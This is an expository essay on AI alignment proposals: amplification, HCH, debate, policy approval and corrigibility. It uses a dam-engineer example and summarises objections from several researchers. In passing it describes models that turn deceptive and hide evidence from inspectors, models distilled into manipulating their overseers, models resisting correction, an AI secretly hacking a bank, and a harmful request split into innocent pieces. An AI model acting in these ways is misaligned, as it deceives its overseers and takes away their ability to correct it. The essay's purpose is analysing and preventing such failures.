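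The harm this does depends partly on how soon the mistakes come to light. Hubinger notes that if bad ideas fail quickly, designers will see the problem, but if they take a long time to fail, training on approval will look better than it is. For example, advice that slowly weakens the dam could earn high ratings for twenty years.

Hubinger also mentions getting HCH back by having the person rate the model's answer on how close it is to the one she would have given before seeing it. This gives up the main attraction of approval, because an answer better than hers no longer scores higher. She also has to read the model's answer to make the comparison, and a persuasive answer could change what she thinks she would have said.

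In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend different answers to the same question and attack each other's claims. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference from amplification is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each smaller question, while in debate the answer comes from a model trained to defend one side.

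Suppose one model's output recommends that the engineer open the gates and gives the embankment a 3 in 10 chance of breaking. A second model's output includes the objection that this figure comes from embankments with concrete cores, while this embankment is made of earth. The engineer can check the objection by looking at ten old records, without working out the whole plan. In the tree of 1,111 people, a judge who follows one disputed answer down through every level looks at only four answers.

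Debate is meant to defeat persuasive wrong answers by having an opponent point out the flaw. This works only if the flaw is easier to explain than to hide. But refuting a one-sentence false claim may take a hundred pages, and the models are still rewarded for convincing the judge. It is also hard to predict what two extremely skilled debaters would do, whereas HCH at least consists of people whose behaviour we partly understand.

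### The safety argument

The argument that IDA would be safe and useful has four premises:

1. The person at the start is trustworthy.
2. A trustworthy person assisted by trustworthy models forms a trustworthy team.
3. A model distilled from a trustworthy team is trustworthy.
4. The resulting models are good enough and cheap enough to compete with less safe ones.

The first three form an induction. M₀ is trustworthy because it comes from the person, M₁ is trustworthy because it comes from the person and M₀, and so on. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes the hope that this process preserves alignment and keeps the overseer smarter than the AI in training.

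The person in HCH has to be honest and careful with every question, including strange ones that might confuse or upset her. According to Hubinger, whether HCH is aligned depends heavily on which humans it uses and how they go about answering. In 80,000 Hours, Christiano says that the human's role becomes minimal by the end of training, when several copies of the AI do most of the overseeing. Her good judgement therefore gives protection only if the models retain it.

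**Amplification.** The team has to keep to her purposes as well as give better answers, and researchers disagree about whether her values would survive many rounds of amplification. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than human colleagues, because designers train them only to solve the problem at hand, so there would be no conflicting interests to manage. But this assumes that the copies are trying to do what their training rewarded, and whether they are depends on distillation.

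A distilled model could give all the right answers in training and still behave differently later. Hubinger splits this problem into two questions: whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective (outer alignment), and whether training would produce such a model (inner alignment). IDA needs inner alignment in every round, because each model helps train the next.

Hubinger considers two safeguards in which the person and her current assistants inspect the model. They could examine it from time to time with tools that show how it works internally. But if it had already become deceptive, it might hide the evidence. They could instead estimate throughout training how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and train it to lower that estimate. This could prevent the model from becoming deceptive, but it could also produce a model that passes inspection without being safe.

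He suggests looking for a simpler property called myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the answer's consequences. Myopia may be easier to check for than the absence of deception. Another difficulty is that the model may become more capable than the team it learned to imitate, if it finds a more efficient way to get the same answers. The inspectors are only guaranteed to be at least as capable as that team. One reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach.

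**Competitiveness.** Christiano includes this premise because AI developers are under pressure not to go slowly while others go fast. Hubinger separates two questions: whether a method is affordable to train with, and whether the finished system can do the work people want from it. The amplified answers needn't make training much more expensive. If each takes as much computation as 500 ordinary answers, but training uses only one for every 5,000 ordinary answers, they add 10 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Whether the system can do the work depends on what HCH can do. If some tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, a system that imitates the tree won't be able to do them.

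Estimates of how much making an AI safe would reduce its performance or slow its development vary a great deal. In a 2017 essay, Christiano put the chance that this strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents of one common type at "perhaps as high as 50%". A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* gave a 10% chance that building an aligned general AI with IDA would take OpenAI at most five times as long as working without restrictions, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He expected the safety restrictions to reduce performance a lot, but said he knew of no strong evidence either way.

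### How errors accumulate

The induction treats a team as either trustworthy or not. If each step only probably works, the chance of failure can grow with every round. Suppose each person in a tree asks ten questions and is right 99 per cent of the time when the answers she receives are right, and that any mistake spoils the final answer. With three levels below the top, all 1,111 answers have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.99^1,111, or about one in 70,000. Perfect distillation doesn't help, because the model learns the mistakes too.

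Voting can help if the mistakes are independent. When three copies answer each question and the majority wins, the chance of a right answer is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 0.9997. The chance that all 1,111 answers are right is then about 72 per cent.

| Rounds of amplification | Answers that must be right | Success with one vote per answer | Success with three votes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
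| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 97% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.0014% | 72% |

With five votes per answer, the chance of success after three rounds rises to about 99 per cent. The votes have to happen at every level. Running the whole tree three times and voting only on the final answers would make things worse, because at least two of the three trees would have to be right, which would happen less than once in a billion tries.

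Assuming that every mistake is fatal is often too pessimistic. In the seven-person tree, the engineer gave the embankment a score of 0.3 and the dam a score of 1, so she opened the gates. Even if A had been certain that the embankment would break, its score would only have risen to 1, and keeping the gates shut would not have looked better. But if B had put the dam's chance of failure at 0.02 instead of 0.1, the dam's score would have been only 0.2, and she would have kept the gates shut.

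Voting is also harder when a question has many acceptable answers. If three copies propose three different flood plans, there is no majority, and the copies have to judge one another's plans. Their judging improves reliability only if they can tell good plans from bad ones.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an online note, explains these conditions and identifies independence as the main limit for checks carried out by language models. It also describes MAKER, a language-model system that used voting to complete a million steps without an error. But MAKER could also check its work by fixed rules, which do not exist for most of the questions that people want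 IDA to answer.

Copies of one person are particularly likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the engineer's copies share a misconception that makes them wrong on 0.5 per cent of questions, and that on the rest each copy makes an independent mistake 0.5 per cent of the time. Each copy is still right about 99 per cent of the time. But with three votes per answer, the tree of 1,111 answers succeeds only about once in 285 tries, and with any number of votes it can't do better than about once in 260. Copies of a distilled model have the same problem because they have the same training.

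If the engineer overrates the danger to embankments because of an accident she saw as a student, all her voting copies remember the same accident and are likely to make the same mistake. Designers could make the copies' mistakes less alike by giving each one different records or wording the question differently. They could also include other people, but the result would no longer be one person's considered judgement.

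## Policy approval and amplification compared

Comments on *Policy Alignment* connect Demski's policy approval with Christiano's IDA. One commenter wanted an example of a policy-approval machine doing something a person wouldn't. A reply gives IDA as an example of something like policy approval that could do many things people can't, such as becoming extremely good at chess or Go. The point doesn't depend on distillation, since a person with enough assistants could do the same things more slowly. Demski wrote that he saw "interesting connections between HCH/IDA and policy approval" and hoped to write more about them. He doesn't appear to have published that comparison, although his 2021 essay *The Pointers Problem* discusses both ideas.

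In that essay, Demski treats amplification as a way of defining what people value. People don't have the processing power to evaluate every option properly by their own values, and it is hard to say what evaluating them more precisely would mean. He lists four possible answers: iterated amplification, debate, coherent extrapolated volition, and recursive reward modelling, in which people specify a utility function with the help of powerful agents they have aligned by the same process.

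Demski says a workable proposal needs both an abstract statement of what it means to amplify someone and a concrete method of achieving it. In iterated amplification, HCH is the statement and the IDA training loop is the method. By the same test, policy approval is incomplete. Its rule specifies what the machine should aim at, but *Policy Alignment* gives no training procedure and uses the name for any attempt to approximate that rule.

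### Siren worlds

Amplification would be unnecessary if a machine could predict how people would evaluate each option and choose the one they would like best. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski explains why this fails even with perfect predictions. People may care about the whole universe, but they can only look at small parts of it. A siren world is a possible future that looks wonderful wherever people look and is terrible elsewhere. Wentworth illustrates this with pictures of a world with a hidden genocide.

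More searching makes the problem worse. Suppose one flood plan in a thousand is good, and one in a million has a hidden fault but looks better to the engineer than any good plan. If the machine picks the best-looking of 10,000 random plans, it has about a 99 per cent chance of picking a good one. If it picks from ten million, it will almost certainly choose a plan with a hidden fault, even though the engineer's judgement is just as reliable as before.

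This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that roughly tracks what people want stops tracking it when someone optimises hard for the measure. One commenter on *Policy Alignment* expected policy approval to suffer more from this than value learning, because a policy is a cruder target than the values that produce it. The rule is partly protected because it averages over complete states of the world, including the parts nobody inspects, so a hidden fault counts against a plan to the extent that the engineer thinks it likely. She might well be suspicious of a plan that looks perfect. But no real person has a probability and a utility for every complete state, so the machine has to estimate them, and a wide search will tend to find the plans whose value it has overestimated. Policy approval therefore also needs an account of how the engineer would evaluate plans that are too complicated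 for her.

Whether amplification can guard against bad plans depends partly on whether people can describe what is wrong with them. Armstrong has suggested that there are no indescribable hellworlds, meaning that every terrible option has a fault that someone could put into words and that would make people reject it. Demski points out that if this is true, debate looks like a good form of amplification, because it systematically searches for objections. Even then, the objection might not be found in time, or the judge might not recognise it among many false ones.

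### Four targets in one flood

Suppose the engineer has four options during the flood. She can keep the gates shut, open them halfway, open them fully, or send water down an old canal that bypasses the embankment. A broken embankment would cost 10 and a dam failure 100. If someone asks her directly, she gives these probabilities:

| Option | Embankment breaks | Dam fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
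| Keep the gates shut | 0 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Open them halfway | 0.4 | 0.12 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Open them fully | 0.7 | 0.05 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| Use the canal | 0 | 0.15 | 15 |

She hasn't worked out the last column. Left to herself, she would keep the gates shut, as she has in every previous flood. If someone showed her the four options and asked for quick ratings, she would rate opening the gates halfway highest, because it sounds like a sensible compromise.

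If she could consult copies of herself, she would ask how the canal plan could fail. As far as she knows, the canal will save the dam unless its rusty inlet jams, which would leave the dam in as much danger as if the gates had stayed shut. She thinks the inlet has a 0.25 chance of jamming, so the dam's chance of failing is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The canal's expected loss is therefore 5, and she would choose the canal.

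| Target for the machine | Action | Human beliefs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy what she would do | Keep the gates shut | Those behind her habits |
| Do what she would approve of | Open them halfway | Her impressions when she rates the options |
| Do what has the highest expected value by her beliefs | Open them fully | The probabilities she gives when asked directly |
| Do what she would judge best after amplification | Use the canal | The probabilities she reaches by working through the parts |

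With any of these targets, the machine uses its own beliefs only to predict the engineer. A value learner would also use them to reason about the embankment and the dam.

Policy approval and amplification recommend different actions here even though the copies found no new evidence. Her direct estimate for the canal was 0.15, but her other beliefs imply 0.05. The perfectly rational human in Demski's rule would never have two probabilities for the same thing, so the rule doesn't cover this case, and a designer applying it has to decide which number is hers. HCH takes the number she reaches after consulting her copies. That number may not be better, because her estimate of 0.15 may reflect a half-remembered weakness in the canal's banks that she left out when she split the question into parts.

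The approval target also changes if she gets more help before rating the options. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano lets the overseer, Hugh, use powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time. Designers can increase this help gradually. The agent, Arthur, could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, assist him while he rates actions, or oversee a more powerful successor. With enough of this help, the engineer would probably switch from the halfway option to the canal, so approval with an amplified overseer comes close to the last target in the table.

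### What the two ideas share and where they differ

Neither policy approval nor HCH needs to separate a person's beliefs from her values. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski imagines an agent that maximises love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may consider a loveless universe almost impossible, or it may not care what happens in one, but its choices are the same either way. As with Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, a value learner has to decide between the two explanations, while policy approval doesn't. A model trained toward HCH doesn't have to either, because it learns only the person's conclusions.

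Both proposals also judge the machine's conduct by human standards, including how much its confidence in a plan should count, but they make very different assumptions about the human. Policy approval assumes a person with coherent probabilities and utilities. Demski says this assumption makes it possible to prove that the machine does what the human would want, in a fuller sense than can be proved for value learning. HCH only requires a person who can answer questions, so it has no comparable proof but can accommodate people whose wishes conflict. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* gives the example of someone who wants to do something but doesn't want to be forced to do it. He thought assuming coherent preferences made approval-based approaches less attractive, because one of their advantages was that they let people express such wishes. Demski agreed that his proposal might be easier than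 value learning to extend to such people, and said he had wanted to deal with the simpler case.

Policy approval, like HCH, describes an ideal, while IDA is a way of training a model. If distillation turned out to be unsafe, that would be a serious problem for IDA but wouldn't affect the policy-approval rule. A flaw in the rule, such as its reliance on updatelessness, wouldn't show that IDA can't work.

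Another exchange on *Policy Alignment* shows that the two proposals differ in how they handle answers the person couldn't have found herself. Demski had suggested that the machine could use its extra computing power to find the best plan by her standards and then tell her. A commenter objected that this depends on how we describe the machine's action. Suppose the engineer believes that a flood simulation finds the best of 100 possible gate settings 95 per cent of the time. By her beliefs, the rule "report whatever the simulation finds" has a 95 per cent chance of giving her the right answer. But if she hasn't seen the result, the report "use setting 37" has only a 1 per cent chance of being right.

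The commenter thought the machine should evaluate the particular report, and would therefore withhold it. If "tell her the right answer" can count as a single action, he argued, so can "do the right thing", which would bring back the unrestrained optimisation that the proposal was supposed to prevent. Demski replied that he would try to write a proof that the machine could do what he had claimed. One way to defend his claim is to have her judge only rules that specify a procedure. She has some idea how reliable the simulation is, but she can't tell from "do the right thing" how the machine would decide. This distinction is unnecessary in HCH, because her copies could check the simulation's calculations and arrive at setting 37 themselves, though this might take an enormous number of copies.

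### Taking probabilities and utilities from HCH

We could try to combine the proposals by asking HCH for the probabilities and utilities in the policy-approval rule. The rule would then use beliefs that the engineer had thought through. The machine could also use those numbers to compare millions of plans without asking HCH about each one. This works only if HCH's answers are consistent with one another.

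Suppose the designer asks the tree three separate questions about tonight. It gives a 0.5 chance that the rain will continue, a 0.2 chance that the dam will fail if it does, and a 0.02 chance that the dam will fail if it stops. Together, these answers imply a 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11 chance of failure. When the designer asks directly how likely the dam is to fail, another copy looks up dams of the same age and answers 0.2. An emergency measure that would remove the danger costs 15, and a dam failure costs 100, so the measure is worth taking if the chance of failure is above 0.15. The machine takes the measure if it uses the direct answer, but not if it uses the other three. The answers can conflict even if each copy was careful, because none of them saw the others' work.

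More thinking time may not fully solve this. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski suggests that human probabilities are probably incoherent for reasons besides people's failure to work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Utilities can conflict too. If one part of the tree prefers plan A to plan B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, no utility function fits all three answers.

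Asking for the probability of every complete state of the world would also take too long. Even 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. The designer could instead ask the tree for a network that shows which facts depend directly on which others. If each fact depends on at most three others, and the links never form a loop, 240 probabilities are enough for all 30 facts. Any numbers between 0 and 1 in such a network define a single coherent set of beliefs, but the designer gets this coherence only by ignoring answers that don't fit. In the dam example, a network built from the first three answers would give 0.11 and leave out what the other copy learned from the records.

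It would be better to show the engineer the conflicting estimates and ask her to resolve them. She might find that most of the old dams failed in storms much worse than tonight's. This is close to Demski's suggestion that HCH might become coherent if its deliberation eventually corrected every Dutch book. But 240 probabilities form 28,680 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when someone compares more than two answers (the dam example takes four). If people check only some combinations, a machine searching through millions of plans may favour those that look good because of a contradiction nobody noticed. Incoherent answers could therefore expose people to the siren worlds that amplification was supposed to protect them from.

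Designers could avoid extracting probabilities by asking the tree directly which policy the machine should follow, but the answers might still be inconsistent. One tree might decide at noon to pay for moving the flood barriers, and another at one o'clock to pay for moving them back, even though nothing had changed. Asking about a whole policy at once reduces this risk but makes the question much harder to split into parts. The combined proposal is most convincing for a small model of a particular decision, where people can check whether the numbers are consistent. Nobody has shown that HCH's answers would be coherent enough for a machine that needs beliefs about everything.

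### Approval-directed agents without IDA

Some researchers like the idea of a machine guided by human approval but doubt that amplification could produce one. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues for separating approval from amplification in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). "Act-based" means the overseer judges the agent's actions one at a time instead of giving it a long-term goal.

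Byrnes starts from Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), which describes two forms of wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. In what Demski calls the easy problem, an agent that maximises the output of its utility function has a reason to rewrite that function. Designers can remove this reason by having the agent evaluate plans with its current utility function, which will usually give a low score to a plan for replacing it. In the hard problem, an agent that maximises a human's evaluation has a reason to deceive or manipulate her. The approval-directed solution likewise has the agent evaluate plans by what she thinks now. She would presumably object to a plan for brainwashing her, even if she would praise the result afterwards.

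Demski raises two objections, which Byrnes explains with his own examples. First, a real person can't do the evaluating. Even a human considers several plans a second, and a useful AI would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Its plans would also be expressed in concepts that people can't read. Designers would therefore have to train a model to stand in for the person, and the model might at some point stop agreeing with her. Second, the stand-in limits what the AI can do. If an AI inventing new technology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, a model of its current supervisor can't evaluate the idea because the supervisor doesn't know what it means.

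IDA is meant to meet both objections by training the stand-in on the judgements of a person whose assistants become more capable each round. Byrnes doesn't believe it would work well enough to matter for very powerful AI. A reader of his essay suggests a smaller remedy, rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas in terms the simulated person understands. An unfamiliar concept must have come from other concepts, some of which may be easier to grasp, and if the AI can't explain it, she can reject the plan. Policy approval suggests another answer, which is that the supervisor needn't understand the resonances if she has good reason to trust the method behind the recommendation to explore them.

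IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* also collects several doubts about whether approval-directed agents are a separate kind of agent. One is that an agent that maximises approval still picks the action with the highest score. Supporters expect it to avoid extreme optimisation because people would disapprove of that, but they haven't specified mathematically what it would do instead. Until they do, it may be as vulnerable to siren worlds as an agent that pursues a goal.

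Byrnes looks for evidence in human psychology. He imagines Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Considering the trick feels wrong because Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the plan now. Byrnes concludes that a powerful general intelligence can work this way, at least sometimes. He admits that Alex may still deceive Hugh for strong enough reasons, and that he doesn't know whether the comparison leads to a solution to either of Demski's objections.

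One commenter asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval differed from what is actually good. Byrnes answered that he was trying to understand how such motivation works and had no plan for building a safe AI. IDA partly addresses this problem because a real person can keep supplying new judgements while the model is training. Those judgements can correct the model only if she still cares about the same things when most of her information comes from the model's copies.

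## Whether amplification preserves the human's values

An HCH tree consists of copies of one person, all trying to help, but it might still give an answer she wouldn't stand behind. HCH itself might go wrong, in which case a model that imitated it perfectly would go wrong too. Or HCH might be fine and the model might fail to imitate it. It matters which of these problems an objection is about, because better training can't repair HCH, and choosing wiser people can't repair a model that doesn't behave like them.

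### Why the tree might be trustworthy

Designers can choose and instruct the people in HCH, so Hubinger hopes that all the optimisation (the search for options that score well by some standard) will come from humans with ordinary motives. Elsewhere he suggests telling them never to run arbitrary computer programs by passing the steps from copy to copy. A tree that did this could end up running an AI with its own aims, even if everyone in it carried out their steps honestly. Another rule might forbid searching through every possible answer for the one that people would like best.

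Such rules make HCH less capable. A reader pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its members refuse to answer anything except simple arithmetic, so calling it safe means little without saying what it can do. Hubinger accepted this, and he thinks an HCH of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other systems than to be unsafe.

### Groups that do what no member would choose

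Another reader replied to Hubinger that human society is also made of humans, and often does things that no intelligent person would choose. Yudkowsky made a similar argument against Christiano in 2018, saying that if good people operate the parts of a giant computer by hand, their goodness doesn't affect what it computes. He added that letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because none of them understands what the computation is for.

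His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. He imagines people who start out knowing only arithmetic and have one day each, long enough to learn some algebra. He doesn't see how they could invent the technique except by following steps that none of them understood, in which case none of them could tell whether the process was serving good or bad ends.

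Christiano agrees that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole, but he argues that a system turns against people only if some optimisation process inside it pushes it that way. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. He also expects that even people with little time will eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether hard thinking can be split into parts, and he hoped to find simple tasks to test this.

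Real organisations offer some evidence, though Wentworth and Wei Dai interpret it differently. Dai observes that economists trace most of the inefficiency in organisations to members who want different things, which copies of one person would in theory avoid because they share the same aims. Wentworth replies that he worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared an aim but still had plenty of coordination problems.

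A participant in the discussion supported Wentworth with an example from his group house. Early in the pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped. The housemates had always trusted one another, but they had lacked an easy way to find out how much an outing mattered to one person and how much its risk mattered to the others. Dai answers that HCH has unlimited labour for finding such things out. If he is right, these problems would make the tree bigger and IDA slower, but they would not make the answers work against the engineer.

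### Copies that lack context

A copy who sees only a fragment of a problem may do harm without knowing it. Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) describes an agent that is driving someone to an important meeting when it comes across a pigeon in the road. Whether the agent may run over the pigeon depends on whether it is a common bird in a city with too many of them or the last male of its species. Armstrong argues that each assistant needs either the full context or instructions covering every trade-off it might meet. Giving every assistant the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and writing complete instructions is about as hard as specifying human values.

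A harmful request can also reach the copies in harmless pieces. Someone who wants to flood the lower streets unnoticed might need to know how fast the gates open, when the night patrol checks the embankment and at what level the alarm sounds. Three copies could each answer one of these questions in good faith. The person at the top sees the whole request, so she can refuse it or tell her copies what their answers are for. That protects against plainly harmful requests, but not against a plan whose harm appears only when the pieces are combined, if nobody who sees the whole plan understands it.

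Even a small misreading can change the result. Suppose the engineer asks a copy, C, how much worse a dam failure would be than a broken embankment. C asks C1 how many people a dam failure would endanger, and C2 how many a broken embankment would endanger. C1 counts people who could drown and answers 2,000. By the same standard, C2 should answer 200, but she includes everyone whose cellar might flood and answers 1,000. C divides one number by the other and reports that a dam failure would be twice as bad, instead of ten times.

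In the seven-person tree, the engineer used a ratio of ten, so the dam scored 0.1 × 10 = 1 against the embankment's 0.3, and she opened the gates. With C's ratio of two, the dam scores only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she keeps them shut. Everyone does the arithmetic correctly and nobody's values change, but the tree's answer now gives a wet cellar the same weight as a threatened life.

C can catch the mistake if each answer comes with a note on how the copy reached it. She then sees that C1 counted possible drownings and C2 counted cellars. She asks a fresh copy how many people could drown if the embankment broke, gets 200, and reports a ratio of ten, so the gates open. The correction takes one extra question, but C has to know what the numbers are for and how the copies reached them.

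### Messages that spread through the tree

Longer answers also let bad ideas spread. Wentworth imagines a person far down the tree who ignores her question and instead returns an urgent message, with a supporting argument, for whoever asked the original one. If the argument is compelling enough, each person passes it up, whether or not it is true. As with Christiano's "virus", someone has to write such a message first, but in a very large tree someone probably will.

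In a tree where everyone asks ten questions and there are nine levels below the top, a billion people sit at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes a message of this kind, 1,000 messages start upwards, and each must persuade nine people in turn, the last of whom is the engineer. A message that persuades one reader in ten has a one-in-a-billion chance of persuading all nine. One that persuades nine readers in ten has a chance of 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The tree therefore selects for persuasiveness even though nobody in it intends to. Hubinger calls this memetic selection and names it as a source of optimisation that designers would have to keep out of HCH.

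The message could also arrive in the original question, as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. Since either could corrupt real people, the fault would be in HCH itself, and a perfect imitation would reproduce it. One reader suggested putting the copies in a science laboratory, where they could test many of the claims they receive. A laboratory would help them check claims about embankments, but it would help less with an argument about what the engineer ought to value.

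*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that AI models that share a long-term memory could spread bad values in a similar way. It suggests that amplified oversight might help people notice the spread, or predict it before they deploy a model, though the methods might not be robust.

A stricter defence is to let each copy see only short, simple messages, so that they can't contain a corrupting argument. But if a copy could send only a number, she couldn't explain that she had counted cellars, and C wouldn't have caught the mistake. Readers of Hubinger's argument also doubted that people restricted in this way could do complex work without running programs they didn't understand, which Hubinger wanted to forbid.

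### Searches that nobody understands

Some problems may be too hard to solve without searching through very many possibilities. Yudkowsky expects trouble if the tree becomes large enough to run such a search for whatever its members approve of most. Something much cleverer than the members would then be looking for ways to make them report high approval, and he expects it would exploit their weaknesses. Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search, and says that if they do, "we're back to square one". The siren worlds described earlier are examples of what such a search could find.

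A person may start such a search without realising it. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong imagines someone who asks several copies of a model for a plan, gives each a different starting point, and stops as soon as she sees a plan she likes. Distillation then produces a model that is good at reaching a plan she will accept. After a few more rounds, Armstrong expects the model to be extremely good at manipulating her. Looking for signs of corruption can make things worse, since it favours models that appear uncorrupted. The problem begins with her habit of accepting the first plan she likes. She could have the same habit in HCH, but distillation builds its results into every later assistant.

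Armstrong also describes goal-directed behaviour that starts with the humans. A person helping to train an early model might distrust whoever will oversee the later, more powerful ones. She could have her assistants work out how to phrase reports, and which tasks to delay, to steer those overseers towards what she thinks is right. The next model would then learn to manipulate people from her, despite her good intentions. Armstrong thinks both problems would be easy to patch, but he doubts that patching the problems people happen to think of would ever show that none remained.

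A designer could forbid all such searches, but the system would lose some ability. One participant in the discussion with Hubinger worried that many problems can't be solved without these searches, including finding better ways to split up questions than people already use.

### Carrying alignment from one round to the next

Armstrong's objection to the induction in IDA's safety argument is that an AI is normally aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Writing Tₙ for the tasks that model Mₙ performs and Pₙ for the policies it can choose from, he distinguishes two claims:

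- If Mₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Mₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.
- If Mₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Mₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁.

He thinks designers could probably find a process that satisfies the first claim. IDA needs the second, because each model takes on harder tasks and has more options than the last. An earlier model may have behaved well only because it was too weak to do harm or had never found a harmful policy.

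A commenter gave the example of a series of models, each using ten times as much power as the one before, starting from one watt. Nobody minds for the first few rounds. After ten rounds the model uses 10 gigawatts, which is a problem, and after nineteen it uses 10 billion gigawatts, which is a catastrophe. The fault was there from the start, but checking the early models' behaviour would not have revealed it.

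When Armstrong put his objection to Christiano, Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger by alignment. An aligned model takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the next model. Armstrong accepts that this property passes from round to round but finds it much less intuitive. He suspects that any property people can specify will fail to carry over, be too narrow to make a powerful system safe, or already contain everything we want, so that the induction adds nothing. He also allows that the induction might work but that only a step or two of it would be needed.

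A reader replied that the early models needn't be maximising any simple utility function. A model could want to help people, realise that it doesn't yet know how, and so ask them and defer to them. It might stay that way for many rounds before it learned their values well. Christiano's hopes for amplification depend largely on this possibility.

### Corrigibility

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed, helps them clarify their preferences and leaves them in effective control. A corrigible AI also helps ensure that their AI systems keep doing these things. The word often refers to narrower behaviour, such as letting people use an off switch.

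Corrigibility is appealing because the model needn't have learned anyone's values exactly. Suppose a reservoir model has learned that a dam failure is eight times as bad as a broken embankment, when the engineer would say ten. If it simply pursues the values it has learned, it has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected model would sometimes make choices that are worse by those values. A corrigible model helps the engineer check the number because she would want it to be right. It also aims to build successors that share her preferences, even though its own estimate of them is imperfect.

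Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that models that start close enough to it tend to become more corrigible and better aligned. In amplification, the values of a growing team may drift, but the team will keep trying to notice and correct the drift unless it becomes large enough to destroy the team's corrigibility. He thinks corrigibility is easier to learn than human values because a model can predict that people dislike being lied to without knowing them in detail.

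Yudkowsky doubts that the basin exists. He suspects that a broad range of systems would seem corrigible until they were powerful enough to stop, and that a much narrower range really would be corrigible. He would rely on a principle of corrigibility only if it were simple enough for people to write down and check, since a principle learned by a weak AI might produce extreme behaviour when a much more intelligent one reconsiders it. Christiano expects corrigibility to influence how a model reasons at each step, and doesn't think the model would treat it as a principle to reconsider. He thought there was about an even chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists and will be important in analysing AI systems. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or found a training method that they believed would ensure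 corrigibility.

### Learning to defer in small pieces

Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) connects this hope with the defence against corrupting messages. People can't fully explain how they work out what someone means, or how they balance a request against that person's other wishes. Like a translator's feel for a language, they can use this knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. If designers break every task into tiny pieces for safety, the people being imitated can't apply it. Dai expects the result to be an overly literal overseer who misreads requests without realising they were ambiguous. A more amplified system could try to learn what it lacks from people outside, but it would again have to choose between large pieces that might corrupt them and small ones that leave too much out.

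Christiano answers that many of the resulting mistakes would be failures of competence, which the person could still correct. In Dai's example, someone asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano wouldn't call this incorrigible, but he would if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it.

The way people split up a question can also remove corrigibility. Christiano warns against first asking what the user values and then asking which behaviour is best according to those values, because the second question treats a guess as final. An AI that took it literally would have no reason to learn more, and might treat the user's ability to interrupt it as an obstacle. He would ask instead, "Given my best guess about what the user values, what should I do?" Even a request for the fastest way to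 make toast should include a request for the drawbacks of that method. He says he doesn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

One commenter thought that overseers with plenty of information might be competent but fail to keep the system's intentions safe, while overseers with tightly restricted information might keep its intentions safe but lack competence. He was unsure whether any level of restriction in between would do well enough at both. Christiano awarded $5,000 to Dai's essay and the discussion around it in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest for objections to his approach.

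### When the model is only a rough copy

All of this could work in HCH and still fail in training. Yudkowsky finds exact imitation exciting because a perfect copy of a good person has that person's virtues and nothing extra. In ordinary training, designers check only the properties they can measure. They can test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals.

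An imperfect copy may keep more or less of this advantage, depending on how it differs from the original. A model that behaved exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be fine, but one that merely passes for him in conversation could have any flaw that people can't detect. Yudkowsky also argues that imitating someone is generally harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that plays exactly like a particular master than one that beats him. An AI that could imitate people faithfully enough might therefore already be dangerous, and designers would have to trust it before amplification had helped them.

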